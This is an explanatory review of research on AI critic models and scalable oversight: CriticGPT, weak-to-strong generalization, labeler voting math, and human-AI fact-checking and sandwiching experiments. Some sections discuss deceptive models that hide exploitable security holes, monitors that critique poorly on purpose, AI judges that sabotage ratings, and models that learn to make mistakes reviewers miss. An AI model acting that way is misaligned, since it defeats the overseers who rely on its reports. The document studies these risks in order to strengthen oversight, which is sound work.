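A critic helps only if it can put into words what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues therefore also trained their models to discriminate, or answer yes or no to whether a summary contained a flaw. They then had each model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. First, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. Second, they had the model critique both summaries, asked a person how serious each valid critique was, and kept the summary with the less serious problem. If the yes-or-no ratings pick better summaries than the critiques do, the model can detect signs of poor quality that its critiques don't convey.

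The ratings did pick better summaries, and their advantage was about the same for small and large models. On some artificial tasks, including addition, critiques did better than ratings, probably because a perfect checker replaced the person and filtered out the false critiques. Overall, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

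The gap between the flaws a critic can detect and those it can explain convincingly matters because RLHF can reward flaws that labelers overlook. If a critic can detect that some code is insecure but cannot write a critique that convinces the labeler, the flaw still gets through. If the gap stays constant as models grow, using a larger critic won't close it.

Some of the gap may come from the model guessing that a summary is poor without knowing what is wrong with it, rather than from noticing specific flaws and not reporting them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could make such a guess by recognizing the writing style of a careless labeler. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls the gap "surprisingly small" and reports that OpenAI struggled to find a clean example of it in toy tasks or in code. Leike was still worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

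### What happens if people judge alone

Another argument for critics is that people won't be able to supervise advanced AI systems without them. Leike told Filan (2023), in episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that RLHF assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. If AI systems were doing as much research as millions of people, he argued, nobody could look at all of it, and reviewers would miss important bugs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said "we fundamentally don’t think that RLHF will scale".

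The main experimental support comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which used a small model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels − small model's accuracy).

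Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model would score 80% with correct labels. If the student scores 70%, it has recovered half the gap and learned to do the task better than its supervisor.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks but rarely more than 20% on reward modeling. Reward modeling is the relevant task here because RLHF uses human labels to train a reward model. Leike told his audience that the students' results on it were "basically mostly flat", meaning that a much bigger student did hardly better than its small supervisor. If the same holds when people supervise models more capable than themselves, those models will mostly learn to match human judgment, including its mistakes, and much of their ability will go unused.

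Leike acknowledges that this is an argument by analogy because people are not small models. A poor result with one training method may also improve with another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an extra step that trained the student to generate text like that in the reward modeling data raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10–20%. More importantly, showing that unaided labels will stop working doesn't show that critics will work, since a labeler with a critic might be only a slightly better weak supervisor.

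### Full effort as a defense against deception

Elicitation means getting a model to use all of its ability on a task. A critic that reported every flaw it could detect would be fully elicited. Leike makes what he calls the "bold claim" that solving elicitation would solve much of the problem of deceptive models, such as a model that hides security holes in its code to exploit later.

His main reason is that developers use models to train and monitor other models. If detecting a hidden flaw is easier than hiding it, a monitor working at full ability should catch an agent of similar ability. He also argues that a model that puts all its ability into its task has none left for plotting. Finally, developers who are good at elicitation can train a model to deceive them and test whether their defenses catch it.

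The argument about monitors is plausible but depends on detection being easier, which Leike questions in his essay for code that is too dangerous to run. It also requires the monitor to try, and a deceptive model could critique poorly on purpose. Leike says that measuring how far a model is from full elicitation is very hard when nobody knows the right answers. The argument about spare ability is weaker. Leike concedes that a model could behave well on almost every task and wait for a rare opportunity. He replies that it would still have to spend some capacity each time on deciding whether to act, but that might take very little. Training deceptive models is still a useful test of defenses, though it covers only the kinds of deception that developers manage to produce.

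### How far the method has to reach

Leike does not expect critics to work on every task or for every future model. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* says that recursive reward modeling "won’t scale indefinitely" but that it only needs to scale far enough to supervise AI that does alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. That AI would then help align its successors. Supervising it is easier than supervising an AI that runs a company, for example, because the research model can be narrow and work without internet access. It also doesn't have to compete in a market, so developers can accept methods that make it slower or more expensive.

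One objection is that some false claims are much easier to make than to refute. To refute the claim that a large number is prime, a critic may have to find its factors, which can be extremely hard. Similarly, a model might reliably predict that a drug is safe without being able to explain why, and a human supervisor could not tell this prediction from an unfounded claim. Leike answers that the critic can point out the lack of evidence, and people can then reject the work. This is safe, but it means rejecting good work too, and he accepts that the loss could be substantial.

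The plan also depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike argues that if it weren't, human researchers couldn't recognize each other's solutions and the field would be in trouble anyway. That is a reason to hope the premise is true, but not much evidence for it. Proposals from a model that has learned to please its evaluators are also harder to evaluate than those from an honest colleague. Leike said in his 2023 talk that training would encourage proposals that look good to people but have fundamental flaws.

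By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was more optimistic about reaching this goal than ever. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that people will be able to read and understand the work of an AI that does research at about their own level, and that such an AI could work out how to align superintelligence if humans could. But he writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight of "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to define, without much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could add little.

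Leike counts automated alignment research among these tasks. He hopes to avoid the problem by having AI work on the parts of the field where researchers can already measure progress, such as how often a model misbehaves in automated tests. If that succeeds, alignment research could speed up a great deal without critics having to help people judge work beyond their understanding.

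## The case that critics are quality control for ordinary human feedback

The view that critics are quality control is based simply on what CriticGPT did, while the hope that they will help supervise superhuman work depends mostly on what future critics might do. CriticGPT reviewed short programs like those programmers check every day, and it pointed out mistakes that a more thorough or better-informed reviewer could often have found alone. Such a critic is useful, as a spell-checker is to a proofreader, but its success is weak evidence that critics would help with work that nobody can check.

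### Work that people could already check

Human labelers had already inserted or reported every bug in CriticGPT's two main test sets. McAleese and colleagues blamed the unaided labelers' poor results on short reviews and unfamiliar libraries more than on the difficulty of the bugs. An employer could address these problems by paying for more thorough reviews and hiring people who know the libraries. The researchers write that it is "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models. Labelers apparently felt able to do the work, since they could decline a task but turned down only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English.

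However, a labeler who misses a subtle flaw has no reason to think the task is too hard for them, and a bug that one person inserted may still be too hard for others to find. The argument is therefore stronger for the bugs in ChatGPT's own code, which labelers had already detected. Better-paid experts might have closed much of the gap on both sets of bugs. That is a reasonable guess, but the study had no such group to test it.

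Leike made a similar point about current tasks in general, saying that for now "we can just pay a bunch of humans" to provide the answers, though he expected this to stop being true. Human competence also seems to have contributed to other successes in the field. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods were effective, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

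### Buying more labels instead

If critics mainly catch careless mistakes, hiring more labelers should achieve much the same thing, but whether it does depends on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which distort labels in a consistent direction. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that random errors change from one attempt to the next while systematic ones recur, so repeating the labeling helps tell them apart.

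Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for combining labels by majority vote. If 2N + 1 labelers judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N,

where i is the number of labelers who are wrong and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways of choosing them. For three labelers this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly one is wrong.

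Suppose labelers judge whether programs are sound. In this invented example, each labeler errs 25% of the time on ordinary programs and 60% of the time on misleading ones, whose flaws look like good practice.

| Labelers voting | Majority wrong, ordinary program | Majority wrong, misleading program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 73.3% |

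On ordinary programs, a critic that cut one labeler's error rate from 25% to 15% would help about as much as adding two labelers, so the developer could choose whichever was cheaper. Sheng and colleagues also found that buying repeat labels for carefully chosen items generally works better than buying them for every item, which makes extra labelers a stronger alternative to the critic.

In the 2022 experiment with summaries, a critic raised the share of planted flaws that labelers found from 27% to 45%. If two unaided labelers each had an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them would find it 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²). The true figure would probably be lower, since a flaw that one person misses tends to be hard for others too, and somebody would have to sort the pair's valid complaints from the invalid ones. Still, a second labeler might have helped nearly as much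 as the critic. The critic's clearest advantage was that it saved labor, since labelers who used it took only slightly longer.

### Mistakes that more labels make worse

On misleading programs, every additional pair of labelers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can happen even when people are good judges in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying, where jurors may usually be wrong even if they are right about most cases.

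Such items may be rare at first, but training can make them more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI agents that do alignment research, but the reasoning applies to any model trained on human approval, because the model loses reward only for mistakes that reviewers catch.

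Systematic errors are also hard to notice in the data. *Beyond correlation* warns that measures of agreement between raters are not designed to detect them. Five labelers who all miss the same security hole agree perfectly, so a developer who buys extra labels only where labelers disagree won't recheck that program. Variation that looks random may also have a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeler's state during the work systematically distort preferences, and whether the reward model then learns the distortion. For example, if tired labelers tend to prefer shorter answers, collecting more labels from tired people won't remove that bias.

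A critic can help with misleading programs because it gives labelers information they lack, but it corrects the majority's verdict only if it brings their error rate below 50%. If it lowers the rate from 60% to 55%, it achieves something that adding equally mistaken unaided labelers could not. The majority would still approve the flawed program, though, and a reward model fitted to their choices would still favor it, only less strongly. If the critic lowers the rate to 40%, a majority of five is wrong 31.7% of the time, and each further pair of labelers makes the majority more likely to be right.

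In the summary experiment, labelers with the critic still missed 55% of the planted flaws, which is above the 50% threshold. This result is only suggestive, because the average may hide flaws that most labelers missed alone but found with help, and a labeler who misses one flaw may still reach the right overall verdict. A specialist who recognizes the security hole, or a test that triggers it, could also bring the miss rate below 50% without a critic.

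Theorists who work on debate, in which two models argue and a person judges, face the same problem. According to Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asking people more often can deal with noise in their answers, but systematic errors require different questions. He suggests assuming only that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions. The model arguing against a claim may then overturn any human answers it chooses, up to that fraction, so the claim can win only if the argument for it survives errors on that scale. The fraction is difficult to measure, however, because trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on everyday questions therefore does not make the procedure safe.

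### When labelers share a critic

The formula for majority votes assumes that labelers err independently. Even if they work in separate rooms, their errors may not be independent, because shared evidence also makes people's judgments agree, including their mistaken ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A critic's comments are shared evidence for everyone who reads them.

Suppose that a critic judges 90% of the ordinary programs correctly, and that labelers adopt its verdict 40% of the time and otherwise judge as they would have alone. The critic lowers a single labeler's error rate from 25% to 19%, and the error rate of a five-labeler majority from 10.4% to 8.3%. But a majority of nine is wrong 6.7% of the time with the critic and only 4.9% without it. When the critic is wrong, each labeler has just a 45% chance of being right (0.6 × 0.75), so adding labelers makes the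 majority more likely to be wrong, as it does on misleading programs. With enough labelers, the majority would be wrong about exactly the programs that the critic gets wrong.

In general, this happens once labelers copy the critic more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the time, where p is their accuracy when they judge alone. For labelers who are right 75% of the time, this threshold is one third. A critic can therefore make each labeler more accurate while turning random errors, which extra labels would have removed, into systematic errors that extra labels can't remove. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of this kind.

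Using several critics would help less than it seems if they share blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that shared weights, data and training methods may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people. It also argues that recursive reward modeling and debate lack a good way to combine evidence from correlated sources. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, so CriticGPT may tend to overlook some of the mistakes that ChatGPT tends to make.

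*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* proposes using unaided and AI-assisted judgments as two safety filters and deploying a system only if it passes both. The assisted check might catch flaws that people overlook, and the unaided check might catch flaws that people miss because of the critic's arguments. Developers would also reject more safe systems. The proposal is for tasks that people already feel able to judge, so it treats quality control as a worthwhile aim of scalable oversight research.

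### Help for the judge without training the model

Another reason to see current critics as quality control is that most experiments leave out the training that oversight theory relies on. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this objection in the discussion of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* (2025), Open Philanthropy's guide to projects it hoped to support. He said much of the previous year's scalable oversight work was "inference-only", meaning that researchers applied the methods to finished models without using them in training. But, he wrote, "all of the theory depends on equilibrium behavior which you only get via training".

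In an equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the ideal case, the critic has learned to find any flaw that a person would confirm, and the model that writes the answers has learned to avoid such flaws because they lower its reward. The absence of a valid complaint is good evidence of a sound answer only if both models have learned this. An experiment with a finished model can measure how many of its existing mistakes a critic catches, but not which new mistakes the model would learn to make once its reward depended on getting past that critic.

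The objection applies to about half of the CriticGPT experiment. OpenAI trained the critic by reinforcement learning, but on a fixed collection of answers, and it did not use the assisted labels to train the model that wrote those answers. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues did train the answering model against a critic, which partly answers Shah, although the judge was not a person.

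Shah made the objection as a supporter of this research. He listed scalable oversight that actually trains the systems among the areas he was most excited about, and he gave debate an over 50% chance of producing decent results in some language-model task by the end of 2025. He also proposed replacing the term "scalable oversight", which people use in conflicting ways, with "recursive techniques for reward generation". A single round of critique that produces no reward for the model under review would hardly count as such a technique.

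### Checkable by whom, and at what cost?

The quality-control view depends on a distinction between work that people can check and work that they can't. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the difference is mostly in how much human time checking takes. In the case he considers central, AI systems take a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them but don't have time to do this for all of them. A good oversight method gives better judgments for the same amount of human time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise defines the problem in terms of behavior beyond people's ability to "efficiently judge". By these definitions, a critic that saves an expert an hour is doing scalable oversight, even if the expert could have judged the work without it.

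Whether work can be checked also depends on who is checking it. Bowman and colleagues designed experiments around tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists can't. For example, a cryptographer might easily spot a flaw in a program's encryption that a web developer with the same years of experience would miss. A critic that explains the flaw makes supervision possible if only the web developer is available, but saves money if the company training the model could have hired the cryptographer.

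These arguments make the distinction between scalable oversight and better reinforcement learning from human feedback less clear, but they don't show that critics are necessary. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. For instance, $2 million would buy 1,000 labels at $2,000 each, which is enough for ten hours of an engineer's time per label at $200 an hour. With ten hours instead of the fifty minutes or so that labelers spent in the CriticGPT study, a specialist could check a lot of difficult code without a critic, though not always soon enough. Slow labels can hold up AI agents waiting for approval, and they make training less effective when the model is supposed to learn from feedback as it goes.

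Part of the distinction still holds. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that judging one would take more than an AI project's entire budget, which makes the check unaffordable or impossible with no practical difference between the two. He doubts that the first dangerous models will be far enough ahead of people to act that subtly. But much easier work can also be beyond a group of labelers if they share a misconception and more time only makes them surer of the wrong answer. In that case, a larger budget helps only if it pays for different knowledge or a different way of checking.

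Researchers could test this by giving unaided reviewers more time, better tools and more expertise, and seeing whether their verdicts approach those of labelers with a critic. If they do, the critic is a more efficient way to get judgments that people could have made without it. If they don't, the critic may be supplying something the reviewers lack, or it may be convincing labelers of false claims. Researchers can tell which only by using tasks with known answers.

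## Do critics make people's verdicts more accurate?

RLHF trains a model on labelers' verdicts, not on the flaws they list. So whether critics are a first step towards supervising superhuman work or quality control for ordinary labels, they have to make people's verdicts more accurate. Researchers can measure this when they know the right verdict and people can see everything they need to reach it. In these experiments, the gains so far have been small and have depended heavily on how the AI presents its help.

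### Judging code without running it

Leike described the most direct test, from OpenAI's work on critics, in his July 2024 talk. The researchers took programming problems with test cases and collected a model's solutions, some that passed the tests and some that failed. People then tried to tell the good solutions from the flawed ones, with or without the critic's comments. They could not run the code or write their own tests. If bugs are easier to confirm than to find, people who see the comments should recognize more of the flawed solutions.

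People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike, who had introduced this experiment as "the real test", called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He said such evaluations are very noisy because people are not very good at the task, and he hoped a critic built on a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

An inconclusive result is weak evidence against critics, because a modest improvement is hard to detect. Suppose people judge 60% of solutions correctly alone and 65% with a critic. An experiment would need nearly 1,500 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Yet a five-point improvement would be valuable in a large set of labels.

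The ban on running code makes the result harder to interpret. It forced people to rely on their judgment, as they must on work that has no tests. But it also ruled out the easiest way to check a reported bug, which is to run the program on an input that should trigger it. The experiment may therefore understate how much a critic helps programmers who can run code, although those programmers would also be more accurate without a critic.

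### How people can find more flaws and judge no better

CriticGPT clearly helped labelers list more bugs, but its effect on their verdicts was hard to detect. False alarms are one possible reason. In the invented example below, a critic raises the share of faulty programs that a labeler rejects from 60% to 80%, but its mistaken complaints also lead the labeler to reject more sound programs.

| | Labeler alone | Labeler with critic |
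|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 60% | 80% |
| Sound programs rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Verdict accuracy if 80% of programs are faulty | 66% | 78% |
| Verdict accuracy if 50% are faulty | 75% | 75% |
| Verdict accuracy if 20% are faulty | 84% | 72% |

The labeler finds a third more of the faulty programs in every case, but accuracy rises only when most programs are faulty. In general, if f is the share of programs that are faulty, a critic improves accuracy only when

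f × (rise in the share of faulty programs rejected) > (1 − f) × (rise in the share of sound programs rejected).

Every answer in CriticGPT's main test sets was flawed (f = 1), so false alarms would not have lowered verdict accuracy. A developer might still prefer the stricter labeler, because approving a security hole can do more harm than discarding good code. But telling a labeler to reject anything doubtful might make them stricter in much the same way, without a critic.

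Many flaws also make no difference to the verdict. A labeler who has found one bug that breaks a program gains nothing from hearing about three more. When labelers compare two answers, finding another flaw matters only if it changes which one they judge better. In the 2022 experiment with summaries, critiques mostly helped people find minor flaws, which are less likely to decide a comparison.

A list of flaws may not even reveal what its writer concluded. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study of reviews for a machine learning conference. An AI model read four reviewers' written criticisms of a paper and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8, so at least one thought much less of the paper than the written criticism implied. Similar critiques can therefore accompany quite different verdicts, and counting flaws is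 a poor substitute for checking the verdicts.

The same study warns about anchoring, the tendency for the first information people see to pull their later judgments towards it. A detailed AI critique can cover many issues, but its choice of issues also influences readers. For example, a labeler who starts with a critic's five complaints may check all five carefully and not look for other problems.

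### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, provides more detailed evidence from fact-checking. Participants recruited online read sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and decided whether each was accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers as the truth.

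The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them 80.6%. The first improvement came from combining the two without showing people any AI output. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain from dividing the work like this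 is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on them),

which here is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate may be slightly generous, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

Next, they tested whether AI assistance would make people more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. This was uncertain because the assistant was worse at these sentences than the people it was helping. One group worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. In *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk about the project, Bridgers had explained that the average result can mislead because assistance may help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong. The researchers therefore reported both cases.

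| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided participants when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, accepting wrong claims because they came from the AI. The two effects nearly canceled out, leaving a small overall gain that was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve the problem, even though low confidence should have been a warning. Participants who saw only the verdict and the confidence also did significantly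 worse than unaided participants when the AI was wrong.

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They gave participants no conclusion to copy, so participants had to judge the evidence themselves. The quotations came word for word from websites, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have remained useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made little difference to accuracy (68.7%). In another version, participants saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Participants may have ignored the reports, which were long and written by an AI with no training in arguing both sides.

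CriticGPT's critiques contain both kinds of help. They quote code, which the labeler can inspect, and make claims about what is wrong with it, which the labeler may simply believe. The fact-checking results suggest that critics should give people as much as possible to check for themselves, such as an input that makes a program fail. But these results come only from sentences on which the AI's confidence was low. An AI's conclusions do less harm where they are nearly always right, but people also have less to add there.

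### Practice and pay

To get reliable majority votes, the researchers repeated the version with quoted evidence and collected more ratings. Combining these ratings with the AI's high-confidence verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people worked without assistance. But some of the two-point gain may have come from practice, because the repeat was open to people who had taken part before, while the unassisted votes came from the first round.

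A later round with practiced participants supports this explanation. They judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly without help, slightly above the 73.3% that less practiced participants had achieved with quoted evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Majority votes combined with the AI's high-confidence verdicts were 90.3% accurate without assistance and 90.5% accurate with evidence. Showing practiced participants everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

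We would expect this result if the assistant were a form of quality control. It gave inexperienced people an advantage that they later gained from practice alone. The comparison between rounds was not randomized, and practice may help less with tasks that need years of training. Still, a study that tests a critic only on newcomers could easily overstate the critic's value to a company with experienced labelers.

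Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful, by offering some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus raised unaided participants' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided participants with the same bonus. Too little effort therefore did not fully explain the over-reliance. Every form of assistance also made participants slower.

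### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach well because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gains extend to other tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources, including long reading-comprehension exercises, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. About 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Even people without the study's assistance could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

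The main comparison used 952 questions, after the researchers excluded one source on which the AI was nearly perfect and set aside others for tuning the method. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and human majorities 49.9%. The best way of combining them was right 69.3% of the time, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

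The gain could have been larger. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy. But it was hard to know when to trust the people. The AI's confidence was often about the same whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception transcripts it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. People also weren't reliably more accurate than the AI where its confidence was lowest. On 122 such questions, human majorities were right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so giving them all to people would have lowered accuracy.

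Xu and colleagues tried two forms of assistance on these 122 questions. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's main answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when that answer was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Overall majority-vote accuracy rose by only about three points.

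People adopted the AI's suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They also tended to anchor on the first of the two suggestions, even when the second was correct. But this over-reliance was less damaging than in the fact-checking study, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw the suggestions were no less accurate than unaided people, most of whom also got these questions wrong. The suggestions helped people recognize right answers but did little to help them correct the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of a critic.

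The second method, subtask delegation, resembles amplification, except that the AI breaks up the question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and answered those for which its confidence was at least 80%. People answered the rest, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The paper's introduction says this improved human accuracy, but in its overall results accuracy fell slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3%.

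The effect of delegation varied widely between tasks. It helped with reading comprehension, where the number of correct majority answers rose from 6 to 10 out of 16, and with questions that required looking up several separate facts. On graduate-level science questions, the number fell from 6 to 1 out of 12. On the deception transcripts, people working alone were right about 9 of 17, but with delegation none were judged correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

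This failure is relevant to critics, even though the method is not a critic, because help that directs people's attention can also direct it away from what they are supposed to judge. For instance, a critic that comments mostly on style could distract a labeler from a security hole, even if all its comments are true.

### Advice on what to check

A list of things for people to check themselves should prevent over-reliance more than any other form of help. *Confirmation Bias* tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, in order of priority.

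The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have done slightly better by accepting every one. Experts thought that whenever the AI was wrong, at least one suggestion would probably point people in the right direction. But after doing their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

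In an earlier experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, 192 people discussed similar questions with a chatbot. Afterwards, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers, which did not significantly raise overall accuracy but did help when the AI was wrong. This benefit is promising but not established, because the comparison was not one of the study's planned tests and showing both sides gave fact-checkers no such benefit in the DeepMind study.

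Wen and colleagues showed people an AI's answers and critiques of those answers, and the results look more encouraging. People were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two subjects, two models and three stages of critique. Their advantage was at most 8.6 points.

However, Wen and colleagues had removed every question that the models always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. That left the questions the models answered inconsistently, and people helped most on similar questions in the DeepMind study. People also saw two answers to each question, so a disagreement between the answers could reveal that at least one was wrong. In ordinary use, a model may make the same mistake every time. It will also get many questions right every time, and a person can only lower the accuracy on those.

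### What is left for a person to add

When people are more accurate than the AI, a critic can help just by catching what they miss. When the AI is more accurate, people improve on its verdicts only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. If they learn to agree with the AI, their accuracy rises, but only towards the AI's level, and a developer could get the same labels more cheaply without them. The most informative comparison is therefore between critic-assisted labeling and AI verdicts alone, rather than unaided labelers.

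*Confirmation Bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but they did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI.

Even so, people and AI make different mistakes. In one set of deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. A developer could send possible social manipulation to people and possible technical threats to the AI, regardless of how confident the AI is. But Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the disagreements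 afterwards, so it needs testing on new cases.

Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. One is that people are by definition more accurate about what people want. A commenter on an earlier post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues disputes this, arguing that people answer the same question differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. The objection seems right for hard moral questions. It is weaker when a labeler is saying which of two summaries they find more useful, but a critic also has little to correct in that case.

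The other reason is that an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings. A human verdict could then be valuable as an independent check, even if it were less accurate on average. But this argument supports human labeling more than it supports critics. A person who reads the AI's critique before reaching a verdict is no longer an independent check on that AI, so a developer worried about sabotage would want at least some verdicts from people who had not seen the critique.

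The experiments may also become harder to run. Each needed a trusted answer key, usually from experts or tests. Jain and colleagues expect such keys to become harder to obtain as AI improves. If AI judges become as good as experts, researchers may need new ways to tell whether a person using a critic has reached the right verdict.

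## Does the help hold when the judge could not check the work alone?

The fact-checkers and freelancers in those experiments could look up almost anything they needed. Critics count as scalable oversight in the strict sense only if they also help people judge work they couldn't check alone. Researchers can't test this directly on superhuman work, because nobody would know whether a person with a critic had judged it correctly. Instead, they take questions with known answers, withhold something the judge would need to answer them, and use the known answers only for scoring.

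### How to handicap a judge

Researchers call the best-known design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. Bowman and colleagues, who took the idea from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, give the example of people without medical training trying to get reliable medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on a great deal of good research, but also on discredited research and uninformed social media posts. The participants may question or retrain it however they like, but they can't ask a doctor or read the medical literature. Doctors grade the advice at the end. A method that kept passing such tests might also work where no doctor knows the answer.

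Testing judges who lack knowledge is realistic, since future supervisors will also know less than the models they supervise. But somebody has to know the answers, so these tasks are never beyond everyone. Researchers can control the knowledge gap more easily by showing a text to the assistant and hiding it from the judge. However, a judge who sees the right passage can usually understand it, whereas a person might not understand a superhuman model's reasoning even after reading all of it. Using a weaker language model as the judge creates a gap in reasoning and makes thousands of trials practical, but a weak model may fall for arguments that a person would see through, or the reverse.

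### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching in which people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, many in specialized subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

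| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
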